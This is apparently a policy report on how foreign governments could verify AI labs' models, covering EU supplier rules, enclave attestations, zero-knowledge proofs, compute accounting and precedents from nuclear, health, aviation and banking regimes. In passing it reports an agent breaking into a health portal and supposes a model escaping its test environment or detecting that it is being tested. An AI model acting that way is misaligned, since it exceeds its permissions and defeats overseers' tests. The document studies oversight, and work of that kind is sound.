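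A critical supplier that refuses to cooperate risks a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a lab with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €1.1 million a day, or roughly €200 million over six months. That total is only a sixth of the maximum fine under the AI Act, but the penalty would grow each day the lab refused to cooperate.

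The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Regulators update the list every year, so they could add a lab if enough banks came to rely on its models. Until then, if a cloud company sells a lab's model to banks, regulators can ask that company how secure and reliable the service is, but it may know little about how the lab trained or tested the model.

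The tests for designating a supplier as critical consider how much banks depend on it, not how much damage its product could do to them. A tool that could help criminals break into banks across Europe would therefore not by itself make its developer a critical supplier. Eurozone banks still had no access to Mythos in July, so they did not depend on it.

Banks with access to a lab's models could test the lab's claims on their own systems. Linklaters (2026) reports that the European Commission and ENISA planned to produce guidance by the end of 2026 on how AI companies can give European organisations access to advanced models for cyber defence. The guidance would give banks common terms to ask for, but would not oblige labs to accept them.

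### What falls outside finance

Financial authorities ask about hacking because it could stop payments or start a run on a bank. Their mandates give them little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or produce sexual imagery of children. A bank supervisor would probably not have heard about OpenAI's Medicare breach through these channels either, since the agent broke into a health portal.

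Financial authorities study AI companies as borrowers and investments. The ECB estimates that eurozone banks have lent about €62 billion to AI-related companies, or 1.2% of their total commitments to corporate borrowers. In his August letter, Bailey also warned that investment links between AI companies and cloud providers could spread losses across markets and borders, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). A finance ministry can use such information to prepare for a lab's bankruptcy, but not to judge whether the lab's models are safe.

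Secrecy lets supervisors exchange sensitive findings, but it also keeps those findings from other parts of government. A health ministry in an FSB country generally has no right to see what a bank told its supervisor about Mythos, even if the ministry's hospitals use some of the same software as the bank. The ministry still benefits when the software's maker issues a patch. But bank supervisors are unlikely to have asked about some things the ministry may want to know, such as whether a model gives dangerous advice about medicines.

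## Technical proof that does not rest on trust

A health ministry that wants to know whether a foreign model gives dangerous advice about medicines needs to run its test on the model. The lab won't send the model's weights abroad, because anyone who has them can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. The ministry doesn't want to send the lab its questions, because the lab could train the model to answer exactly those. Cryptographers and chip designers have found ways around both problems, though the lab still has to agree to take part. Researchers have made these methods work on models smaller than the frontier ones.

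### Hashes, enclaves and attestations

A lab can publish a cryptographic hash of a model's weights, as Anthropic did in April 2026 for its descriptions of unfixed flaws. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows how to work back from the code to the weights or to make two different files with the same code. Publishing the hash commits a lab to one exact model without showing it to anyone. But a new hash doesn't indicate how much the model has changed, so a trivial update looks the same as a dangerous one.

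A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens inside, even with full control of the rest of the computer.

An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about which software or model the chip ran. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and lets anyone check the signatures. If somebody changes one line of the enclave's program, the attestation will contain a different hash.

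### A secret test of a secret model

Suppose Kenya's AI institute has written 300 multiple-choice questions in Kiswahili about medicines. It could test an American lab's model in eight steps.

1. The lab publishes a hash of the model's weights. The institute publishes a hash of its test, after adding random characters so that nobody can guess the questions and check the guess against the hash.
2. Both sides read the program that will run the test, agree on it and compute its hash.
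3. An enclave starts the program and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs an attestation covering both, and each side checks that the program is the agreed one.
4. The lab encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and uploads them. The institute does the same with its questions and the correct answers.
5. The enclave computes the hash of the weights and stops if it differs from the published one.
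6. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, without a network connection, and the program counts the correct answers.
7. The chip signs a statement containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, for example 288 out of 300.
8. When Kenyan hospitals use the model later, the lab runs it in enclaves that attach an attestation to every answer. The hospitals' software rejects any answer whose attestation has a different model hash.

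The enclave releases only one number because a dishonest institute could write a "test" that tried to copy out the weights. A score between 0 and 300 carries just over eight bits of information, so stealing even a small model, with eight billion parameters stored at four bits each, would take nearly four billion tests. But the institute then can't read the transcripts, as AISI does, to find out whether the model cheated or why it failed.

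### What the signed score proves

The signed score shows that this exact model got 288 on this exact test. Kenya doesn't have to take the lab's word for which model was tested, or worry that the lab weakened the model for the test.

The signature doesn't make the test any better. If the questions are too easy, or the model detects that it is being tested, the chip will still sign the misleading score. The score also doesn't cover any stronger model that the lab has withheld.

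It also does not show what the model could do with added tools. A model that can search the web or run programs may succeed where the bare model fails. Filters are separate from the weights too. When Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 in June, it could have done so without changing the weights or their hash. A lab can include its filters and standard instructions in the hash, but it then needs a new test whenever it changes them.

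Each attestation covers only the answer it comes with. A lab could give Kenyan hospitals the tested model and everyone else a different one, and all the attestations would be genuine.

The lab can also refuse to run the test, and its host state can forbid it. The US government might object less to this kind of test than to the access it cut off in June, because the foreign institute would receive only a score.

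### A prototype and its costs

The eight steps closely follow a design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The University of Cambridge team built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

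| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Graphics chip without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much as normal. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor instead of the graphics chips that normally run AI models. The enclave itself slightly more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the total to about five times the normal cost.

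Kenya could afford its test even at the prototype's prices. At 500 tokens per question, the test would use 150,000 tokens, cost about $8.70 and take 23 hours. But at that speed, one of AISI's hacking attempts would take nearly 21 months using its full budget of 100 million tokens. The simulated network would also have to run inside the enclave.

The lower score on general knowledge comes partly from the compression. An enclave can attest that a compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. A government checking for dangerous abilities would therefore want to test the full model.

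Secure enclaves are still difficult to use for frontier models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes and that current enclave technology is typically unsuitable for running them at scale. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the enclave would have to protect the data travelling between them.

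### Who could forge an attestation

A government that relies on an attestation trusts the chip's maker instead of the lab. That may not be much of an improvement for a foreign government, because most of the leading makers are American, and Amazon, which supplied the prototype's enclaves, is also a major investor in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's enclave could then leak the weights or the questions.

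Physical access is a more immediate problem, because the lab that wants a good score may own the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they extracted signing keys from Intel processors by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. A lab with such a key could sign any score it liked. Running the test in a neutral data centre, on machines in tamper-evident cases, would make such an attack much harder.

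*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough, but it assumes that the cheater is a government with ample money and experts. Kenya may not need such strong protection against a lab acting alone. A lab could afford the equipment for an attack, but several engineers would have to keep the secret, and the lab could lose customers around the world if it were exposed. The survey's assumption would apply if the lab's own government helped it cheat.

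### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Amina has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben shows her the balls, hides them behind his back, and chooses whether to swap them. He then shows them again, and Amina says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

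A lab can use the same principle to prove that the model it committed to produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. The proof depends on mathematics, so a foreign government can check it without trusting any chipmaker.

Checking can also take far less work than running the model. Most of the work in running it is multiplying large grids of numbers, and multiplying two 5,000 by 5,000 grids in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the result with about 75 million. The checker multiplies the claimed result by a random column of numbers, then multiplies the same column by the second grid and the first grid in turn, and sees whether the two answers agree. A wrong result is very unlikely to pass. Modern proofs use related random checks and add steps that hide the numbers.

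Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof of this kind lets the lab see the questions, because the lab has to run the model on them. But if the lab publishes its commitment before it sees the questions, it can't retrain that model to pass. Kenya could write a new set of questions for each model.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that the proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters, and that each proof is about 19 megabytes. By default, a proof covers only the next token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, which is enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. At the speed Solberg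 gives, proving Kenya's 300 answers would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 45 minutes.

FlashProve's proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. No lab would do that for every answer, but a government could ask for proofs of a random sample. If a lab had secretly used another model for 10% of its answers, 50 random requests would include at least one of those answers with a probability of

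1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

The government would have to choose which answers to check after the lab had given them. Otherwise the lab could use the right model only for the answers it knew would be checked.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves all the steps of a 4,096-token exchange with Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, which a government could download and test anyway. Its proofs would show whether a company that hosts such a model is running the version it advertises.

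Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic rounds differently from one machine to another. FlashProve's version picked a different next token from the original at 7% to 9% of positions in two sets of texts, and Sable's did so at about 14%. If the lab serves the original to customers, the proof is about a slightly different model. Serving the whole-number version would solve this, and Solberg's tests suggest it need not be much slower. With 32 requests at once, the whole-number version produced text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version.

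*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the computation behind the answers customers receive. At the default settings, however, a lab could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings catch more but need more samples, so the proofs take more computation.

### Looking for a model the lab has not declared

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months, so inspectors could look for an undeclared model through compute accounting, which means checking what all of a data centre's chips were doing.

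Suppose a data centre with 10,000 AI chips runs for 90 days. It has 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours to account for. The lab's records explain 95% of them, which leaves 1.08 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the missing hours could supply

1.08 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a sixth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same 5% gap would be enough to train a model above that threshold, so larger data centres need more exact accounts. Even exact accounts could miss a small job, such as retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards.

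The inspectors also have to check that the records are true. They can re-run a random sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but rounding differences could make an honest lab look dishonest. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these differences exactly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers zero-knowledge proofs of training instead. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the main part of a proof for a 512-token sample took up to 131 seconds. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, so such proofs could only spot-check its training.

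Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could eventually use three technical methods, along with whistleblower programmes and interviews, to verify compliance, even by a government determined to hide a violation. For now, such a government could probably get round the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about the violation and how well they keep it secret.

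### What works now and what needs hardware or access

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) found that most of the methods it covered needed years of research, but argued that physical access could often replace those methods. For example, inspectors can count chips and install cameras without waiting for chips that securely report their own location. The paper also estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

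| Method | What works today | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Any model | Only the lab's agreement |
| Attested test | Small models on ordinary processors | Enclaves that span many AI chips and resist physical attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Whole-number versions of models with up to about 400 billion parameters | Cheaper proofs that cover the model customers use |
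| Re-running declared jobs | Exact reproduction of rounding in software | The lab's records, and a data centre both sides trust |
| Power sensors and data taps | Early research | Tamper-resistant devices installed in the lab's data centres |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible with little preparation | Access to staff, and protection for those who speak |

A lab could on its own offer a foreign government any of the first three, unless its host state forbade it. It could start with the hash, which takes almost no effort. The last three would probably need the host state's consent, because they involve foreign inspectors or equipment in its data centres, or foreign officials questioning people who work there. A country like Kenya is unlikely to get that consent alone, and might depend on a larger agreement that lets it see the results.

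## Lessons from nuclear, health, aviation and banking regimes

Governments have already made agreements about other dangers that start in one country and harm people elsewhere. After reactor accidents, epidemics, air crashes and bank failures, they gave foreigners some right to ask questions and, in a few cases, to carry out inspections.

### A duty to warn after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish officials worked out that the dust had come from the east and asked Moscow about it. Soviet media admitted the accident that evening.

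Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. If an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border, the state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected. It must then promptly send them what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. These duties apply whether a company or a government runs the plant. Affected countries can ask follow-up questions, which the state must answer promptly as far as is reasonably practicable. Each state must also keep a contact point open at all hours, unlike the inbox that received OpenAI's warning about Medicare.

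The convention came into force after only a month, probably because it requires so little. It gives nobody a right to inspect the plant and sets no penalty for failing to report. States can also opt out of the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from used nuclear fuel. No state reported a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues later identified the Mayak plant in Russia's southern Urals as a likely source, but Russia denied it. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply. A neighbour that disagreed could have gone to arbitration or court only after trying for a year to settle the dispute, and only if Russia had accepted the clause allowing this.

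A similar convention on AI incidents could borrow much of this text, including the parts about companies and contact points. But foreign instruments detected the 1986 and 2017 releases without help from the country responsible, whereas when an AI agent breaks into a server abroad, the best evidence may be in the lab's logs. The Soviet government also ran the Chernobyl plant itself, while the US government may know only what a lab has told it.

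### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA can also check some claims for itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA verify that it is not diverting nuclear material to make them.

The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the model agreements for these inspections. A state has to keep accounts of its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors examine the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The difference between the amount in the books and the amount they find is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, but they can make some visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors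 and have its own officials accompany the rest.

Even careful accounting at a large plant can miss enough plutonium for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium from used fuel each year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, they could miss 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors who account for AI chips would have the same problem in large data centres.

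The model agreement also limits how much routine inspection a plant has to accept. For this kind of plant, the usual yearly maximum in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of the kilograms of plutonium it handles:

30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,700 inspector-days.

That is about nine full-time inspectors at one plant. The AI Office's whole evaluation unit, which covers every lab, was only four times that size in July 2026.

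After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those they had been visiting. Routine inspections had covered only agreed points at sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Its main aim, according to the IAEA, is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

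A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare much more, including some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared, since a few particles of dust can reveal uranium enrichment nearby.

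The Protocol also deals with the objection that inspectors will learn secrets. A state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial information or knowledge that would help others build a bomb. The state might cover a piece of equipment, for example, or keep inspectors to a certain route. But inspectors must still be able to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden there. AI labs also have secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the IAEA already inspects uranium enrichment plants, which have such secrets too.

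American companies are already subject to a version of these rules. As a recognised nuclear power, the United States accepted the Protocol voluntarily and can refuse access on national security grounds. The IAEA must notify the US government at least 24 hours before a visit, according to the federal rules published on LegalFix. The site then identifies any national security information and export-controlled military technology. The statute published on Counsel Stack requires the government to give the site's owner written notice before inspectors enter. American law therefore already has a working procedure for letting international inspectors into private premises.

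### What happened when Iran stopped inspections

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its basic inspection agreement, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

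The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. If Iran enriched this uranium further, it would have enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure. The agency can no longer say where any of it is. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

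The IAEA has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. It had planned to inspect the plant the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits it does not know the plant's exact location.

The IAEA's board took 15 months to move from finding a breach to reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States explain that the board had delayed this mandatory step to give Iran more chances to cooperate. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the board voted for the referral by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. It was the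 first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The referral did not reopen the bombed sites to inspectors. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

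Iran says the attacks have made normal inspections impossible. The four Western governments reply that inspectors could safely return now. Iran's argument serves its own interests, but a state that fears another attack does have a reason to keep the location of its most valuable sites secret. The United States or China might likewise worry that what inspectors learned about a data centre would help a rival sabotage it or steal a model.

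Even after losing access, the IAEA knew almost exactly how much uranium it had lost track of. A government shut out of an AI lab would have no comparable figure. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal a theft.

### Answering rumours about an outbreak

Governments also have a reason to keep quiet about disease, since news of an outbreak can quickly stop trade and tourism. China first reported SARS, a deadly new lung disease, to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, about three months after the earliest known case. In 2005, the WHO's members agreed on much stronger rules, the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, which took effect in June 2007.

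Under Article 6 of these regulations, officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two, they must notify the WHO. The text from the Council of the EU gives them 24 hours from when they assess the information. The deadline therefore does little to speed up a government that is slow to assess what its doctors are seeing.

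Article 10 of the International Health Regulations covers events that a state has not reported. If the WHO learns of a possible outbreak from a news story or a doctor abroad, it must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to share the public health information it has. If it turns down the WHO's offer of help, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows when the danger is great enough.

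COVID-19 tested both articles. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent local hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices leaked. The next day, the commission published a statement describing 27 cases, and the WHO's office in China found it online. The WHO asked Chinese officials for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. They replied on 3 January and reported 44 cases.

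Article 10 therefore produced an official answer, although a late one, which allowed the WHO to alert all its members on 5 January. The most useful facts took longer to come out. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by the first days of January, but the rest of the world did not see it until a team led from Shanghai published it on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people. The WHO needed China's consent to send its own investigators to Wuhan, and its staff first made a brief visit on 20 and 21 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

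The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of the WHO's members, concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, and that many governments then wasted February by waiting to see what happened. Better information from China would not have helped those governments much if they were not going to act on it. The panel also wanted the WHO to have the power to investigate outbreaks at short notice and to publish what it knew without a government's approval.

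WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the amendments that members adopted in 2024. The amendments do not give investigators a right to enter a country without its consent. According to the WHO, the amended text took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

The International Health Regulations set no penalty for governments that fail to report an outbreak, and a government that reports promptly may suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

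Article 10 is still the closest existing model for what a non-host state needs. Suppose a former employee told Kenyan officials that a US lab's model had escaped from its test environment. Under a similar rule for AI, Kenya could pass this on to an international body without having to prove it first or having any power over the lab. The body would then question the US government and could expect at least a first reply within a day.

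The reply might not contain much, though, and Kenya would find it harder to check than a report of an outbreak. Other countries can test infected people who travel, as Thailand did when it confirmed a case of COVID-19 on 13 January 2020. But if a lab uses a model only inside the company, other countries may have nothing to examine.

### Relying on another country's aircraft regulator

A country that buys an airliner rarely tests it from scratch. The regulator in the manufacturer's country checks the design and certifies it. Other regulators then validate that certificate, usually by looking closely at new or unusual features and accepting the rest. This saves years of repeated work, and flying became very safe under the system. But if the certifying regulator misses a flaw, the others will probably miss it too.

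The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it soon afterwards. The plane had new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor showed it pointing too high. On 29 October 2018, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

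Most regulators did not wait for the FAA after the second crash.

| March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia grounded the plane, while the FAA said it was still fit to fly |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and others grounded or banned it |
| 13 March | Canada banned it, and the United States grounded it a few hours later |

These regulators could all act without Boeing's records. Two new planes of the same model had crashed within five months, and a regulator could ban the MAX on suspicion and leave Boeing and the FAA to show that it was safe.

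In June 2019 the FAA asked a panel of experts to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) contains the panel's findings. The panel's members came from the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). Its chairman, who presented its recommendations to the Senate Commerce Committee (2019), came from outside the FAA.

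A review panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, an automated flight-control feature of the 737 Max, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and the panel found "undue pressures" on some of them. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle the criminal case.

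European passengers therefore relied on EASA, which had relied on the FAA, which had relied partly on Boeing. A government that accepts an American agency's assessment of an AI model could be in the same position. It would need to know which tests the agency ran itself and which results came from the lab.

Europe avoided the same mistake when Boeing redesigned the software. In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and carry out a broader review of the design. Its own pilots flew the plane in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. EASA also allowed pilots to switch off a distracting false alarm and temporarily barred the plane from some high-precision landings. China did not clear the MAX until December 2021.

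Boeing cooperated with EASA because European airlines could not fly the plane without EASA's approval. The AI Act gives the European Commission similar leverage over labs that want to sell models in Europe. But banning a model protects Europeans less than grounding a plane does, because a criminal abroad could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

AI models are also replaced much faster than aircraft. EASA kept the MAX grounded for more than 22 months, which makes sense for a plane that airlines will fly for decades. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November.

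Air crash investigations may be a better model for AI incidents than certification. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The manufacturer's country may take part, and states must give investigators relevant information on request. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two 737 MAX crashes, although neither country makes large jets. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days, and Ethiopia published one after 25. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach.

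### BCCI and the supervision of foreign banks

When a bank operates abroad, the home supervisor, in the country where the bank is based, shares supervision with host supervisors in the countries where it has branches or subsidiaries. A bank's home country therefore corresponds to an AI lab's host state.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from leading economies, first set out how home and host countries should divide the supervision of international banks in 1975, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed. In 1983 it revised the rules to make the supervisor in a bank's home country responsible for overseeing the whole banking group. This arrangement assumes that the home supervisor can find out what is happening throughout the group and wants to.

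The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exploited that assumption. Its parent company was in Luxembourg, and its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers worked mostly in London. Figures from a House of Commons debate show how far the bank had spread (Hansard, 1992).

| Part of BCCI | Offices | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI SA, the Luxembourg bank | 47 | 13 |
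| BCCI Overseas, the Cayman bank | 63 | 28 |
| Subsidiaries and affiliates | 255 | 28 |

Luxembourg's regulator was responsible for a bank that did almost all its business elsewhere. The Bank of England relied heavily on that regulator, even though the bank's managers were in London. Until 1987 two accounting firms split the audit, so managers could hide losses from one firm by moving them to companies that the other firm examined. The full extent of the fraud began to emerge only when Price Waterhouse took over the worldwide audit and supervisors from several countries began to meet as a group.

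In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a special report from Price Waterhouse on the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). The report, delivered in June, described fraud on a huge scale. Regulators in several countries shut down most of BCCI on 5 July. It owed creditors more than £10 billion, according to *Rounding up the black sheep*.

The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate how British authorities had supervised the bank BCCI. He heard evidence in private and saw everything he needed from the government and the Bank of England. The government then published all of his report except the appendices, according to ministers' statements in Hansard. The report described supervisory mistakes going back to 1980, including failures to recognise important evidence, according to The Independent. A similar arrangement could suit the dispute over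 METR's report on Anthropic, with an investigator reading the sensitive evidence in private and publishing conclusions that others could rely on.

In July 1992 the Basel Committee set four minimum standards:

- A capable home supervisor must oversee an international bank's worldwide business.
- A bank needs consent from both its home supervisor and the host supervisor before it opens an office abroad.
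- The home supervisor must have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
- If a bank does not meet these standards, the host supervisor can restrict it or refuse to let it open.

US and EU laws reinforced these standards. A 1991 US law required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening a branch, and the Fed had to consider how well their home countries supervised them. From 1995, EU law let regulators refuse a licence if a bank's structure prevented effective supervision. It also required auditors to report serious problems to regulators.

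BCCI is only partly comparable to the AI labs. It spread itself across countries so that nobody could see the whole bank, while the leading labs are mostly in the United States, where courts and agencies have ample power over them. But BCCI also shows why a capable government is not enough if nobody is responsible for overseeing the whole company. No American agency supervises an AI lab the way a home supervisor oversees a bank, so a British or Kenyan regulator that asked its American counterpart for the supervisory file on a lab might learn that none exists.

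### Collecting evidence for a foreign regulator

Bank supervisors mostly share what they already know about a bank. Securities regulators, who police the trading of shares and bonds, also collect new evidence for one another. They do so under the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) of their international association, IOSCO.

Suppose Brazil's regulator suspects that someone in New York used inside information to trade shares in São Paulo. It writes to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing the facts, the Brazilian law at issue and the records it needs. The SEC can then make banks and brokers hand over records showing who placed the trades and who profited. It can also question witnesses, and Brazilian officials may attend and suggest questions if American law allows it.

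The SEC can't refuse a request simply because the trades would have been legal in the United States. It can refuse a request in order to protect an essential national interest, but it must explain why. Brazil must keep the material confidential and may use it only for purposes connected with the request. The memorandum sets no deadline for a reply.

IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU) between securities regulators is not legally binding, so it relies on conditions of membership. Before a regulator can join, it has to show that its country's laws let it collect the required records and send them abroad, and other regulators check its answers. This gives countries that want to join a reason to change their secrecy laws. If a member stops cooperating, the others can announce this publicly, suspend it or expel it. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* lists bank, brokerage and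 ownership records among the material that regulators exchange. IOSCO has since added an enhanced version that also covers help with freezing assets.

A narrow version of this arrangement could already apply to AI labs. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the Federal Trade Commission, which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, can use its investigative powers on behalf of a foreign agency. The agency must be investigating consumer deception or something similar, and the Commission can refuse. If a lab had advertised a safety test that it never ran, a Brazilian consumer agency could ask the Commission to get documents that no Brazilian court could obtain. The Act would help much less if a model were dangerous but the lab had told customers nothing false about it. It also expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

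### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who may ask | Deadline | Independent access | Confidentiality | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Affected states | "Forthwith" | None | Only for information given in confidence | None |
| Nuclear inspections | The IAEA | Access after 24 hours, or 2 at some sites | Yes | Managed access protects secrets | Report to the Security Council |
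| Health | The WHO | 24 hours | Only if the state agrees | The WHO may share news of a serious risk | None |
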